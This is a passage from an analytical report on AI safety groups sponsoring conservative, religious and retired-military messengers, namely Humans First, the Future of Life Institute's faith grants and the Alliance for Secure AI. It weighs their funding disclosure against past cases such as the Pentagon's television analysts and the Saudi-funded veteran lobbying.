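The New Republic's *IT’S A GOOD THING* offers a more useful defence. It argues that the Center's people handed the group over to conservatives, which "sounds like coalition-building, not deceit". If the handover was complete, the origins of Humans First matter less over time. The unpaid loan is the main reason to doubt that the handover was complete.

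### Four tests for two messengers

Allen would clearly have spoken out without the sponsor. He had attacked transhumanism for years on War Room and was using the phrase "Humans First" before the talks with the Center that led to the group. He also openly disagrees with the Center's gravest warnings, and he left the group because he disliked the direction it took. His case is close to organic convergence, since the Center supplied an organisation for views he already held.

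By her own account, stories about chatbots manipulating children drew Kremer to the issue. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) adds that she blamed the "monster of social media" and the lack of regulation. Published accounts of her career do not show her campaigning on AI before she met Allen in December 2025, though she had long accused technology companies of censoring conservatives and could plausibly have attacked AI companies without any help.

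The answer also depends on which message she is giving. Most of her April op-ed for The Washington Times (2026) concerned censorship, jobs, electricity prices and children. She also warned that cyberattacks, terrorism and losing control of AI systems "threaten human extinction". The main topics sound like those of a Tea Party organiser who distrusts big companies. The extinction warning is the safety movement's own, and four months after meeting Allen she had probably picked it up from the people around her. She may well believe it, but listeners have little reason to treat it as a conclusion that a conservative outsider reached independently.

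The Center also found Kremer by asking several people for names, which makes her endorsement weaker evidence. She is more valuable as proof that a person can be loyal to Trump and still want AI regulated. That proof depends on her record, which is real, so it holds regardless of how she came to the group.

It is unclear whether the Center can veto anything Kremer says. No published report shows its staff writing or approving her words. Jason Hausenloy, who leads the Center's policy work, said in a personal capacity that its mission and the group's were aligned, particularly in their focus on ordinary people. The campaign against data centres is some evidence that Kremer acts independently, because it relies on complaints about noise, water and electricity that have little to do with losing control of AI. But an organisation that wants AI development to slow down might welcome fewer data centres.

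The Center's role was partly public from the start. At the Manhattan town hall in March, an organiser told Spitfire News that the Center had incubated the group, and Ornstein told NBC News about the loan. But the reporters had to ask, and Schachtel had already published his essay, so it is unclear whether Humans First would have volunteered the information later. Kremer's op-ed identified her as "now at Humans First" and did not mention the Center. It began by warning conservatives about "those who seek to co-opt the movement for their own ends", the same accusation her own group faced.

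Some coverage soon left out the group's origins. In July E&E News' *The right rises against data centers* called Humans First "the group she founded", referring to Kremer, and The Daily Signal called her a co-founder. Even the Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, a critical think tank report, said she founded it. Whether Humans First encouraged this mistake is unknown. Mentioning the Center and its loan in every press release would have made the mistake less likely.

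Humans First is probably not astroturfing in the strict sense, because its organisers acknowledged the sponsor within weeks of the launch. But its description of itself as "grassroots conservatives" is misleading, because people at a research nonprofit founded the group and then looked for conservatives to lead it.

### Who came to the protests

The July protests were the first real test of whether Humans First had a base of supporters. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people marched through rain and wildfire smoke against a planned data centre. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Few of those who spoke to Transformer knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the march, learned only that day that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. Some progressives had already emailed Spaziani to ask whether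 the national group stood for things they opposed.

Elsewhere the crowds were smaller. The Lexington Institute's observer counted 12 to 15 protesters at the peak in Charles Town, West Virginia. Nearly all were elderly, and one wore a T-shirt for a Democratic candidate. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) cites a Fox News review that found sparse attendance at five protests. The review also found that Humans First's website listed an Illinois Green Party chapter as the organiser of a protest outside Chicago.

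This mainly shows that opposition to data centres cuts across parties, though critics took it as proof that the conservative movement was fake. The Daily Signal cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which only 14% of respondents would support a data centre in their community that served technology companies' AI projects. The protesters had their own reasons to be there, and few would have thought of themselves as members of Humans First. Their presence does not show that they want the government to approve AI models before release. If Kremer cited them to Congress as conservatives who support the May letter, she would be claiming support she has not demonstrated.

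### Did becoming conservative help?

Kremer gives a practical reason for dropping the nonpartisan structure. The left and right use different language, she told the Washington Examiner, and "in reality, it just wasn't going to work". People in a movement have to trust those they work with, and her supporters and McCoy's disagreed about almost everything else. Transformer concludes that the attacks also played a significant part, since several of the critics had influence with Trump and he distrusts groups friendly with Democrats.

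The change made the group's leadership match its intended audience. A month later, more than 60 Trump allies had signed its letter, which would have been harder to arrange with a Harris organiser in the office. But while a climate activist on staff was unsurprising when Humans First called itself nonpartisan, once it called itself conservative, opponents could cite any Green Party organiser or liberal placard as evidence that it was hiding its politics. Transformer reports that both the change and the campaign against data centres intensified conservative criticism.

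Because of it, the group also lost Allen, the founder who could best show that he had reached his views independently. Kremer had the stronger claim to represent Trump's supporters, but the Center's people had sought her out, and her past put off some of the pro-business conservatives she needed to reach. Humans First had in effect traded some independence for a better claim to represent Trump's supporters, at a time when its critics were mainly attacking it for a lack of independence.

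By August, conservative outlets were disavowing the group, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), and a source familiar with the administration said that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House. Chris Barron, the group's spokesman and a media surrogate for Trump's 2016 campaign, answered that its leaders had supported the president from the beginning. He was also not embarrassed by the liberals at the protests, since Trump's movement had grown by converting people. That is a reasonable answer for a movement trying to expand, though few of the marchers in Kenilworth seemed likely to become Republicans.

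The critics might have dismissed any group with ties to the Center, however it described itself, and some had commercial reasons to. The attacks started while the group was still nonpartisan, so the April change probably did not cause the charge. But the change did not alter the loan or who had founded the group, and it added a claim that was easier to contradict. If the group had said "conservatives now run this group, which the Center for AI Safety started and lent money to", the message would have been less stirring, but Schachtel would have had much less to reveal.

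An AI safety group can also avoid the problem by campaigning among conservatives under its own name. Public First Action did this in July, when it announced a $15 million project to win Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Republicans who hear from the project can see which organisation is behind it, but the project has to persuade them without appearing to be a spontaneous conservative revolt.

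### The Alliance for Secure AI

Steinhauser, a conservative, founded the Alliance for Secure AI, which launched in June 2025, and is its chief executive. According to the Wikipedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*, he had run campaigns for several Republican members of Congress, including Senator John Cornyn of Texas. The Alliance works with clergy and aims different advertisements at different political audiences. In March 2026 it launched a website that tracks job losses attributed to AI.

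This origin spares the Alliance some of Humans First's difficulties. It did not have to change its politics in public or replace a left-wing staff, and nobody can say that it hired Steinhauser to front an existing organisation. But Steinhauser is a less unexpected messenger than his Republican career suggests, because he is part of the AI safety world. He was one of the people the Center asked for advice on whom to recruit when it needed a conservative organiser, and he later signed Humans First's letter.

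Less is known about who funds the Alliance than about who funds Humans First. Public profiles of the Alliance do not name its donors, and an American nonprofit's published tax return usually shows how much it raised but not who gave it. The Alliance's founder, Steinhauser, is a conservative, but that does not show who pays for the group. He may have raised the money from Republicans who share his worries, or from the same foundations that support the rest of the movement. If it came from the foundations, he could disclose this now, before a hostile reporter does.

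## Grants and training for religious leaders

The Future of Life Institute has been much more open about its grants to religious groups than the Alliance for Secure AI has been about its donors. It published the grant terms and a summary of each project it chose. The Institute had been courting religious leaders since at least 2024, when its staff organised or helped to run meetings in Cambridge, Washington and Abuja. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* gives the reason: about 84% of people follow a traditional religion, but religious views are "largely absent from strategic AI discussions".

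### What applicants had to agree to

The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* invited seminaries, denominations, religious publications, faith charities and universities in any country to apply by 2 February 2026. It offered $30,000 to $300,000 per project for up to three years, and up to $1.5 million in total. The Institute chose 16 projects, so the average grant was about $94,000 if it spent the full amount.

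Applicants had to name "red lines", meaning moral limits that nobody developing or using AI should cross. The Institute told them it was "obviously up to each group to decide what their red lines are". It barred recipients from spending the money on lobbying, political candidates or positions unrelated to AI. US law defines lobbying roughly as trying to influence particular legislation, so a church could still use a grant for a public campaign about the dangers of AI. The Institute listed "public awareness campaigns" and "policy efforts" among the things it might support.

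Applicants were less free to choose their red lines than this suggests. The Institute wrote that religious leaders needed to draw them "above all, to avoid systems that are uncontrollable", and it referred applicants to its own position on AI so they could "assess alignment". Its suggested topics included the wish to "create an AI god" and the possible extinction of humanity. A Hindu scholar and a Baptist pastor could still propose different limits for different reasons, but a missionary who saw nothing in AI to forbid and wanted to use it to translate the Bible would have struggled to write a successful application.

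For projects lasting several years, the Institute commits only the first year's money and decides later, depending on progress, whether to pay the rest. Recipients hoping for the next payment therefore have a reason not to annoy the Institute.

### The recipients and their audiences

Eleven of the 16 projects are Christian. The others include a declaration by Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa, a Hindu statement on AI, and an information programme for Reform rabbis. A network of around 350 churches from more than 120 countries has the largest constituency. This description matches the World Council of Churches. The network plans to agree on red lines and use them to influence how governments regulate AI.

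Three of the American recipients already have an audience:

- The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website, will discuss theologically sound uses of AI on a podcast, at a women's conference and in training for ministry leaders.
- New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, will hold an event in Washington to celebrate Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and unite Catholics against "inhuman powerful AI".
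- A project at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will write a curriculum for pastors on the spiritual and psychological dangers of "social AI".

The Institute lists all of these grants publicly, but few podcast listeners, Catholics at the event or pastors taking the course will ever look at the list.

Some evangelicals learned of The Gospel Coalition's grant from the press. WORLD published *The Gospel Coalition confirms grant from anti-AI nonprofit* (2026) in September. The word "confirms" suggests that someone else raised the subject first. The nonprofit is almost certainly the Future of Life Institute, which would probably reject the label "anti-AI", since it says it wants advanced AI to benefit everyone as a tool. If The Gospel Coalition had announced the grant at the start of its first podcast episode, it could have described the funder and the grant's purpose in its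 own words.

It is less clear what New Polity and the Wheaton project tell their audiences. A line in the event programme and another on the first page of the curriculum would be enough to inform them.

### The evangelical letter to Trump

A year before awarding these grants, the Future of Life Institute helped to publicise a letter to President Trump from two evangelical leaders. Its representatives shared the letter with journalists, Perrigo reported in TIME (*With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*). Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, released it on 21 May 2025. They asked Trump for an advisory council on AI that would include people of faith and ethicists. Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration, and Moore had served on the evangelical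 board of his first campaign.

The Future of Life Institute also hosts the letter, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), on its own web domain, with a form for adding signatures. Moore launched the letter at a panel in Washington with the Institute's Max Tegmark. Will Jones, who leads the Institute's work with religions, moderated. The Institute calls the letter "Rev. Moore's". Neither the letter nor the Institute's account of the event names a drafter, so it is not publicly known whether anyone at the Institute wrote or edited any of it.

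The wording is mixed evidence of the Institute's influence. The signatories told Trump that they did "not want to see the AI revolution slowing" and that America had to win the AI race. The Institute's staff are unlikely to have chosen those lines, since it is best known for a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. But the signatories also supported "powerful AI tools" while opposing "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Seven months earlier, at the Vatican, Tegmark had urged the Catholic Church to draw much the same distinction. Moore may have got it from him or from someone else, since it was already common among people worried about AI.

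The Institute later quoted this sentence in its call for proposals as an example of a red line. An applicant who copied it would have followed an evangelical precedent that the Institute had helped promote.

Moore had views of his own. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, he described himself as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist" and complained that "bad, paranoid policy" had held back American nuclear power for thirty years. An AI safety group scripting his message would not have chosen that comparison. Ted Peters, a theologian who often writes about AI, also decided for himself to sign the letter, explaining in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025) that he thought it was "fairly well-worded".

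Perrigo's readers learned about the Institute's involvement, but many of the conservatives whom Moore and Rodriguez hoped to influence did not. The Christian Post, Fox News and NewsBusters' *‘Divine Providence’ Ordained Trump to Guide and Constrain AI, Faith Leaders Say* (2025) did not mention it, and neither does the letter. If the letter had ended with a sentence thanking the Institute for publicity and web hosting, every reporter and later signatory would have known about its involvement.

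The letter was written in the name of "Christian leaders of the USA". Fox News counted 18 signatories, and the copy on the Institute's website lists 32. One is Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. Rodriguez and four others hold positions in his organisation. The signatories also include a retired Church of England vicar and a man who identifies himself only as "Christian and father". The letter is therefore good evidence of what Moore, Rodriguez and Clay were willing to say to Trump, but weak evidence of what American evangelicals think.

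There is no public evidence that the Institute paid Moore or Rodriguez for the letter. As far as is known, it gave them a launch event, a website and introductions to journalists, which are among the weaker forms of support. The letter would count as astroturfing only if the Institute had organised it and used the two ministers to hide its role. Undeclared help is a better description, though evidence about the drafting could change that.

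### Courses for churches and mosques

The Future of Life Institute also pays for a course that congregations can teach on their own. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, announced the course in October 2025 in *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*. Its partner, AI and Faith, works on the ethics of AI with religious scholars and technologists. The money came from an earlier Future of Life Institute programme that was not limited to religious groups. The two groups planned to begin with evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle.

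*Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, the website for AI and Faith and IST's finished course, offers free Christian and Muslim versions. Each has five units, which take one to two hours to teach and combine technical basics with scripture or theology. In the fifth, participants decide how to apply what they have learned. The organisers expect them to reach different conclusions, and then encourage them to discuss AI at home, in their community and with policymakers. Eight local partners tested the materials, including Lake Avenue Church in Pasadena, Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland and Zaytuna College, a Muslim college in Berkeley.

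The organisers have been unusually open about their funding. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) named the Future of Life Institute in the headline of its announcement, as did AI and Faith, and the course website has an entry on who paid. The text of IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* project page does not name the funder, but the larger gap in disclosure is probably in the classroom, where participants may learn of the grant only if the facilitator mentions it.

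It is harder to tell how much the course steers people's views. University scholars and experts from both faiths helped to write it, and the organisers adjusted the recommended teaching times after the pilots. But IST promised to "channel those voices into policy conversations", which assumes that participants will have something useful to tell policymakers. If a group finished the course and told its senator that AI was mostly a blessing, the organisers could show that they meant this promise. A survey of participants before and after the course, published regardless of the results, would be better evidence than the views of a few enthusiastic pastors.

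The people behind these projects overlap. The Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) introduces 13 advisers, including a Wheaton professor and a member of the Alliance for Secure AI's staff. Vish and Khan, who both work on the course at IST, describe in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (2026) travelling to Washington that June for a gathering on religion and AI organised by the Future of Life Institute's religion team. Such overlap is ordinary in a small field, but it means that the views of several religious AI projects may not be independent of one another.

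The Alliance for Secure AI has its own coalition of clergy, Faith Leaders for Secure AI. The Alliance's *Virtual Convening*, the event page for its first online gathering, showed 59 people registered. A draft web page, the Alliance's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, offers pastors a handbook with "sermon starters" and an eight-week Bible study. Members can sign publicly or privately, and they don't have to make a statement or raise money. The page names the Alliance as the convenor but doesn't name its donors.

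The draft page tells pastors who worry that they know too little about AI that they need only be "a faithful witness". The Alliance adds that some members joined without knowing what an LLM was (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Even a large number of signatures from people who know little about AI is poor evidence on technical questions.

Michael Grayston is a Texas pastor whom the draft page calls the coalition's "founding voice". *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, a TIME article from December 2025, describes a discussion he led at his church the month before. He feared that teenagers who confided in AI companions would become "more and more isolated". The Alliance may already have been in touch with him by then, but a pastor could easily have developed this worry without help.

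### Earlier disputes over climate and immigration

Evangelicals have argued about secular money before. In February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative with a statement that human-caused climate change was real and would hurt the poor most. They called for federal legislation to limit emissions. The signatories included Rick Warren, the pastor and best-selling author, and the president of Wheaton College. The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Hewlett Foundation helped pay for the campaign. The New York Times reported their funding on the day of the launch, so critics could not accuse the campaign of hiding it.

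They objected anyway. Some pointed out that Hewlett also funded groups that supported abortion rights, which made its grant suspect to many evangelicals whatever the signatories believed about the climate. Others disputed the signatories' right to speak for evangelicals. A few weeks before the launch, James Dobson, Charles Colson and other prominent conservatives had urged the National Association of Evangelicals not to take a position on global warming because its members disagreed. The Initiative's leaders defended their position as biblical, based on love of neighbour and the duty to care for God's creation. This was a reasonable answer to the charge of insincerity, but it did not explain why environmental foundations had chosen to fund this group of evangelicals and not Dobson's.

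The campaign had little visible effect on public opinion. A 2018 analysis of Gallup surveys from 1990 to 2015 by the political scientist David Konisky found no sign that American Christians had become more concerned about the environment. Konisky was not testing the Initiative itself, and concern might have fallen further without it. Any group of pastors would have struggled to overcome the recession and the growing split between the parties over climate change.

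In 2010 Marvin Olasky, then the editor of WORLD, wrote that Sojourners, a progressive Christian organisation, had taken money from the liberal financier George Soros. Jim Wallis, the president of Sojourners, denied it and accused Olasky of lying. Public records then showed that Soros's foundation had given Sojourners $325,000 in three grants between 2004 and 2007. Wallis apologised to Olasky and said he had forgotten the grants because they were such a small part of the budget. That may well be true, but by then his denial had done more damage than the grants would have.

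In 2012, Sojourners, the National Association of Evangelicals, Southern Baptist leaders and Rodriguez's organisation formed the Evangelical Immigration Table to support immigration reform, including a path to citizenship. When the Table ran radio advertisements in 2013, conservative critics reported that it was not a legal entity. The National Immigration Forum, a secular advocacy group that had received money from Soros's foundations, handled the Table's advertising. The Table's leaders denied that Soros was paying for their campaign. The writer Eric Metaxas, who had signed the Table's statement of principles, asked for his name to be removed.

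The denial may have been accurate, but listeners could not easily check it because the organisation had no accounts of its own to show where its money came from. Its supporters had to rely on the Forum's word, and the Forum was the secular group whose involvement had caused the trouble.

The Senate passed an immigration bill in June 2013, but the House never voted on it. There is some evidence that the Table's message could persuade people. In research published in 2018, the political scientist Michele Margolis found that appeals from evangelical leaders could make evangelicals more supportive of reform. It is less clear whether such changes last. In a 2015 LifeWay Research poll that the Table helped sponsor, only 12% of evangelicals named the Bible as the main influence on their views about immigration. The following year, about four in five white evangelical voters chose Trump, who had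 promised to build a border wall.

The accusations outlasted the campaigns. In 2024 Megan Basham, a reporter for the Daily Wire, revived the climate and immigration disputes in *Shepherds for Sale*, a book accusing evangelical leaders of serving progressive causes and donors. Several of those she criticised said she had misrepresented them. But the book had exposed many conservative pastors to a detailed argument against taking secular money less than two years before the Future of Life Institute began offering such money.

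### Do open grants solve the problem?

A supporter of the Institute's programme could say it avoids the mistakes made in these disputes. The Institute publishes the list of projects, leaves theology to the recipients and forbids them to spend the money on lobbying. If recipients also tell their own audiences, nobody will be able to force an apology like Wallis's.

The climate campaign shows the limits of this defence. It named its funders from the first day, so critics attacked the funders' other causes. The Future of Life Institute is vulnerable to similar attacks. Much of its money came from a huge gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, and its critics often associate it with effective altruism. A conservative churchgoer may dislike both connections. If her pastor discloses them promptly, she can judge for herself, but she may still conclude that he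 should have refused the money.

Open grants also let the funder decide which believers get a larger audience. Suppose a denomination has ten theologians who write about AI. Three want a ban on machines more capable than people, five care mainly about jobs and children, and two think the technology is a gift from God. A safety group pays for the first three to hold conferences and record podcasts. All three announce the grant and say exactly what they would have said without it. After a year, outsiders would think that most of the denomination's theologians wanted a ban, although none of the ten had changed their mind. The same selection effect weakens a recruited pastor's endorsement, but here it distorts the apparent view of a whole church.

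Religious opinion on AI is varied. Father Michael Baggot, a professor in Rome, advises the makers of a Catholic chatbot and also warns about AI companions. Moore wants "maximal innovation". Michael Toscano and Brad Littlejohn run a network of religious leaders and policy writers that, according to the TIME article, helped shape Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions. Its members also circulated letters from faith leaders against federal attempts to override state AI laws. In *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, MacKenzie publicised a separate letter on that subject for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The letter's 43 signatories came from many denominations and were concerned about the dignity of work, human intellect and consent.

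The application process further limits who is likely to receive a grant. The Institute asked for a proposal of up to eight pages in English, a detailed budget, CVs for senior staff and a nonprofit to receive the money. Wheaton College can provide these easily, but Joseph Hutchinson's small church in South Carolina would find it much harder. His reading of AI through the Book of Revelation might not appeal to the reviewers either. He told Higgins that when people see predictions of doom, they conclude that "the preacher must have been right". Many American Christians probably think about AI in much this way, but a programme that funds curricula and conferences is unlikely to give them much of a voice.

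AI companies also choose among believers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to a meeting with religious groups in New York in spring 2026. Brian Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's liaison to American faith groups, said there was "some aspect of PR to it", though he thought some of the companies' people were asking sincere questions. Both remarks could apply to his own employer. If safety groups stopped making grants, the public still would not hear a neutral sample of clergy, because the companies would have more influence over who is heard.

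The Institute's reviewers judged the applications confidentially, so outsiders can't tell whether the Institute turned down believers who were less worried about AI or whether none applied. It could publish the number of applications and summarize the red lines they proposed without identifying rejected applicants.

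## Retired officers and veterans as paid or coached advocates

Unlike clergy, retired officers draw authority from having commanded people in danger and seen how weapons and orders go wrong. Audiences also tend to assume that they put the country's safety ahead of any party. Torie Clarke, who ran public affairs at the Pentagon from 2001, believed that the most persuasive voices are those that seem authoritative and completely independent. *Message Machine* (Barstow, 2008), a New York Times investigation, describes how her staff saw these qualities in the retired officers who worked as television analysts. The analysts often got more airtime than reporters and told viewers how to interpret events.

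Audiences also have a particular reason to distrust retired officers. Many work for defence contractors as executives, lobbyists, consultants or board members, so their advice on national security may help their employers. In 2010 the Defense Department began requiring the retired officers it hired as "senior mentors" to disclose their finances. *98 Percent of Former Military Officers Drop Out of Pentagon Program*, an analysis by the government watchdog group POGO, reports that 98% of the mentors in the Navy, the Marines and three combatant commands then left. Moore (2011), in *IG*, notes that a pay cap came in at about the same time, so some may have left over pay rather than to avoid disclosure.

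These business ties could give a retired officer a financial reason either to play down AI risk or to emphasize it. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. If an officer on an AI company's board warned that people might lose control of AI, he would be speaking against his financial interest. But an officer who advises a company that tests AI systems would profit from the testing rules that many safety groups want. Listeners need to know about such jobs to weigh an officer's warning properly.

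### The Pentagon's television analysts

In 2002, as the Bush administration prepared its case for invading Iraq, Clarke's office began to cultivate these analysts. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of Matters Related to the Office of the Assistant Secretary* (2011) counts 74 retired officers and others who took part in 147 events by February 2008: 114 conference calls, 22 meetings at the Pentagon and 11 trips to Iraq or the detention centre at Guantánamo Bay. Officials gave the analysts talking points and, in internal documents, called them "surrogates" and "message force multipliers" who would deliver the administration's themes "in the form of their own opinions".

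Unlike most briefings, these gave the Pentagon a hold over the analysts, because many of them profited from attending and officials could stop inviting them. Networks paid many analysts $500 to $1,000 per appearance, and those with fresh inside information appeared more often. Access to senior officials also helped analysts seeking contracts. Timur Eads, a Fox News analyst and an executive at a military contractor, told Barstow that he had sometimes held his tongue on air for fear that "some four-star could call up and say, 'Kill that contract.'" William Cowan, another Fox analyst, said the Pentagon dropped him from the group after he told viewers in 2005 that the war was not going well.

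Some analysts did more than withhold their doubts. Paul Vallely, a retired Army general, toured Iraq with the Pentagon in September 2003 and told Fox viewers, "You can't believe the progress." He later told Barstow he had seen immediately that "things were going south". If that is true, he was neither independent nor sincere when he spoke on Fox.

Viewers seldom learned that the analysts had business ties. Barstow found that several dozen of them together represented more than 150 military contractors. The networks often knew little more than their viewers. CNN employed James Marks, a retired general, for nearly three years before it realised that his other job was to win government contracts, including one worth $4.6 billion to supply translators to American forces in Iraq. Rick Francona, a longtime NBC analyst, doubted that his network knew about the briefings.

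Officials also misled the analysts. During the September 2003 tour, briefers described the Iraqi insurgency as isolated and on the run. That same week L. Paul Bremer, the American administrator of Iraq, privately warned the president about a "growing and sophisticated threat". Many of the people the Inspector General interviewed did not know they belonged to an organised programme.

After Barstow's article, the Pentagon suspended the programme and Congress ordered two inquiries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had to decide whether the Pentagon had broken a ban on spending public money on propaganda. The test in GAO's *Department of Defense-Retired Military Officers as Media Analysts* (2009) is whether an agency conceals that it is the source of a message. The Education Department had failed this test when it hired a commentator to praise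 its schools policy without requiring him to disclose this to his audience. GAO cleared the Pentagon because it found no evidence that officials had paid for favourable commentary or hidden the programme from the public.

The second half of that finding is weak. As evidence that the public knew, GAO cited a front-page New York Times story from April 2006 about a meeting between the analysts and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary. According to Barstow, that story came from a leak, and officials then scrambled to make the meeting look routine. Barstow also reports that the Pentagon told the analysts not to describe their contacts with it, whereas GAO found only a rule against naming individual officials.

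The Inspector General's first report, in January 2009, found that analysts with ties to contractors had gained no competitive advantage. The New York Times questioned the number of analysts the report listed as having no such ties, and the Inspector General withdrew the report that May. The final report, in November 2011, identified 43 participants with contractor ties and again found no sign that any had profited through those ties. Investigators reached this conclusion largely by asking 35 of the 43 whether they had profited. They found that one critic, the retired general Barry McCaffrey, had stopped receiving invitations because of his criticism, but concluded overall that the programme had complied with Pentagon policy.

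Neither inquiry determined whether viewers had been misled about who was talking to them. GAO expressly excluded the question of whether the analysts had disclosed their business ties, and the Inspector General did not ask whether the Pentagon had used them to deliver propaganda. An AI safety group that coached retired officers in the same way could probably also show that it had broken no law, but its audience might be just as angry.

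The exposure hurt the analysts more than the officials who had briefed them. Barstow won a Pulitzer Prize for revealing that the Pentagon had "co-opted" retired generals. Kenneth Allard, a former NBC analyst, said "I felt we'd been hosed" after comparing what officials had told him in private with what later emerged. The scandal also hurt analysts who had done little to deserve it, because viewers who had read about it could not easily tell them from the lobbyists. Of the 74 participants, more than half attended fewer than a tenth of the events, and the Inspector General found no contractor ties for 31.

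### Veterans and the law on suing Saudi Arabia

Unlike the Pentagon's analysts, who knew who was briefing them, some of the veterans who lobbied Congress in 2016 and 2017 did not know whom they were working for. In September 2016 Congress overrode President Obama's veto of a bill allowing families of victims of the September 11 attacks to sue Saudi Arabia. Qorvis MSLGroup, a public relations firm working for the Saudi government, then organised free trips to Washington for veterans who would argue for changing the law. The firm spent more than $270,000 at the Trump International Hotel on six groups of veterans, according to The Week's *Saudi-funded lobbyists reportedly spent $270,000 at Trump International Hotel after 2016 election*, which summarises reporting by The Washington Post.

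The veterans mainly argued that other countries might pass similar laws allowing people to sue individual American service members abroad. William Dodge, a former State Department lawyer, considered this argument false. But it gave veterans an apparent personal stake and made them a sympathetic counterweight to the September 11 families.

*Veterans Say Organizers Concealed Saudi Sponsorship of Their Trip to DC* (McGlinchey, 2017) gives three former Marines' accounts of one of the trips. McGlinchey, a veteran, ran a website highly critical of Saudi Arabia, but the three accounts agree on the main points, and one of the men had not met the other two before the trip. A recruiting email promised "basically like a 5 star vacation". At dinner on the first night, an organiser told about 40 veterans, unprompted, that Saudi Arabia was not paying for any of the trip. The organiser had registered with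 the Justice Department as a Saudi agent three months earlier, for a fee of $100,000. One of the Marines, David Casler, said organisers told them that if anyone in Congress asked, they were "a group of veterans up here on your own".

The organiser had disclosed his own tie in a federal filing, but the veterans and the congressional staff they met were unlikely to look there. The organisers handed out no leaflets on that trip. McGlinchey suspects this was because American law requires a foreign government's lobbying material to carry a notice naming that government. A flyer from the wider campaign circulated in two versions, one with the Saudi notice and one without. The veteran who made the original said in *Document Exposes Inconsistent Disclosure of Saudi Hand in Campaign Against JASTA* (2017) that he had felt no duty to add a notice because he was an unpaid volunteer.

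Other outlets also found recruits who had not known that Saudi Arabia was paying. Organisers told Lorraine Barlett, a retired Army lawyer, that "several entities" were paying. She told The American Conservative, "I was blatantly lied to". Egypt Independent's *Saudis paid for US veterans to lobby against 9/11 lawsuit law* reports that some organisers did not notify the Justice Department of the Saudi role until months later, although the law required immediate notice. The Saudi embassy's chief lobbyist replied that it had encouraged subcontractors to be as transparent as possible, according to News24's *Saudis paid for US veteran trips against 9/11 lawsuit law*.

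Part of the problem was the number of subcontractors. The head of one firm, which reported receiving about $365,000 from the embassy, supposedly told a veteran that he had not known at first who was paying either, because there were two or three intermediaries between him and the Saudis. *Capitol Media Group Didn't Tell Vets They Were Lobbying for Saudi Arabia* (2017) notes that this conflicts with his own registration. The excuse would be convenient for him, but it is possible for someone in a long chain of subcontractors not to know who is paying.

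There is no official finding comparable to those on the Pentagon's analysts. A group of September 11 families sent the Justice Department a 17-page complaint in March 2017. *DOJ Ignores Allegations of Saudi Lobbying Misconduct* (2018) reports that the department had not pursued it by that October.

Two of the three Marines, the brothers Tim and Dan Cord, had enlisted because of the September 11 attacks and blamed Saudi Arabia for them. Tim Cord learned that Saudi Arabia was paying when he asked one of the organisers late on the first night of lobbying. "I'm on their fucking payroll," he told McGlinchey afterwards. By then the brothers and Casler had spent a day helping a government they despised. They went back to Congress the next day but let the others do the talking.

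McGlinchey reports in *DOJ Ignores Allegations of Saudi Lobbying Misconduct* that some other veterans still believed the argument about lawsuits against service members and were at peace with the Saudi sponsorship. So the harm came from the organisers making the choice for everyone, rather than from the sponsor's identity alone or the quality of its argument. A veteran who knew about the sponsorship could have stayed at home, or gone to Washington and told each senator that Saudi money had paid for the flight.

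### The CNA Military Advisory Board

Retired officers can also take part openly in a sponsored campaign. CNA is a nonprofit research company that works mainly for the government and includes a research centre for the Navy and Marine Corps. In 2006 it convened eleven retired three- and four-star officers to study how climate change would affect national security, according to LSU Law's *Climate Change Threats to National Security*. In their report, published the following April, they called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it would worsen instability in already volatile regions. The officers' Military Advisory Board thanked by name the people who had briefed it, including the NASA climate scientist James Hansen.

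Sixteen retired officers wrote the CNA Military Advisory Board's 2014 update, *National Security and the Accelerating Risks of Climate Change*. Its publication details include the sentence "The sponsor for this project was the Energy Foundation," which makes grants to promote clean energy. The officers had put their names to a document that identified its sponsor, and readers who thought the funding compromised the report could discount it accordingly.

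The board's work was well received in policy circles. The Wilson Center's *National Security and the Accelerating Risks of Climate Change* describes the 2007 report as influential "thanks in part to its senior military authors". CNA says an American intelligence assessment confirmed the report's main finding a year later. Both sources are friendly to the board, since the Wilson Center hosted the 2014 launch and CNA is describing its own work. Neither shows that the officers changed the minds of people who doubted climate change.

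At the launch, David Titley, a retired rear admiral on the board, said he was surprised by "how little disagreement there was". CNA had chosen all the officers and they had heard the same briefings, which makes their agreement less surprising. But CNA published the list of briefers, a disclosure few recruited messengers make, so readers could judge whose evidence the officers had heard.

### Military voices on AI

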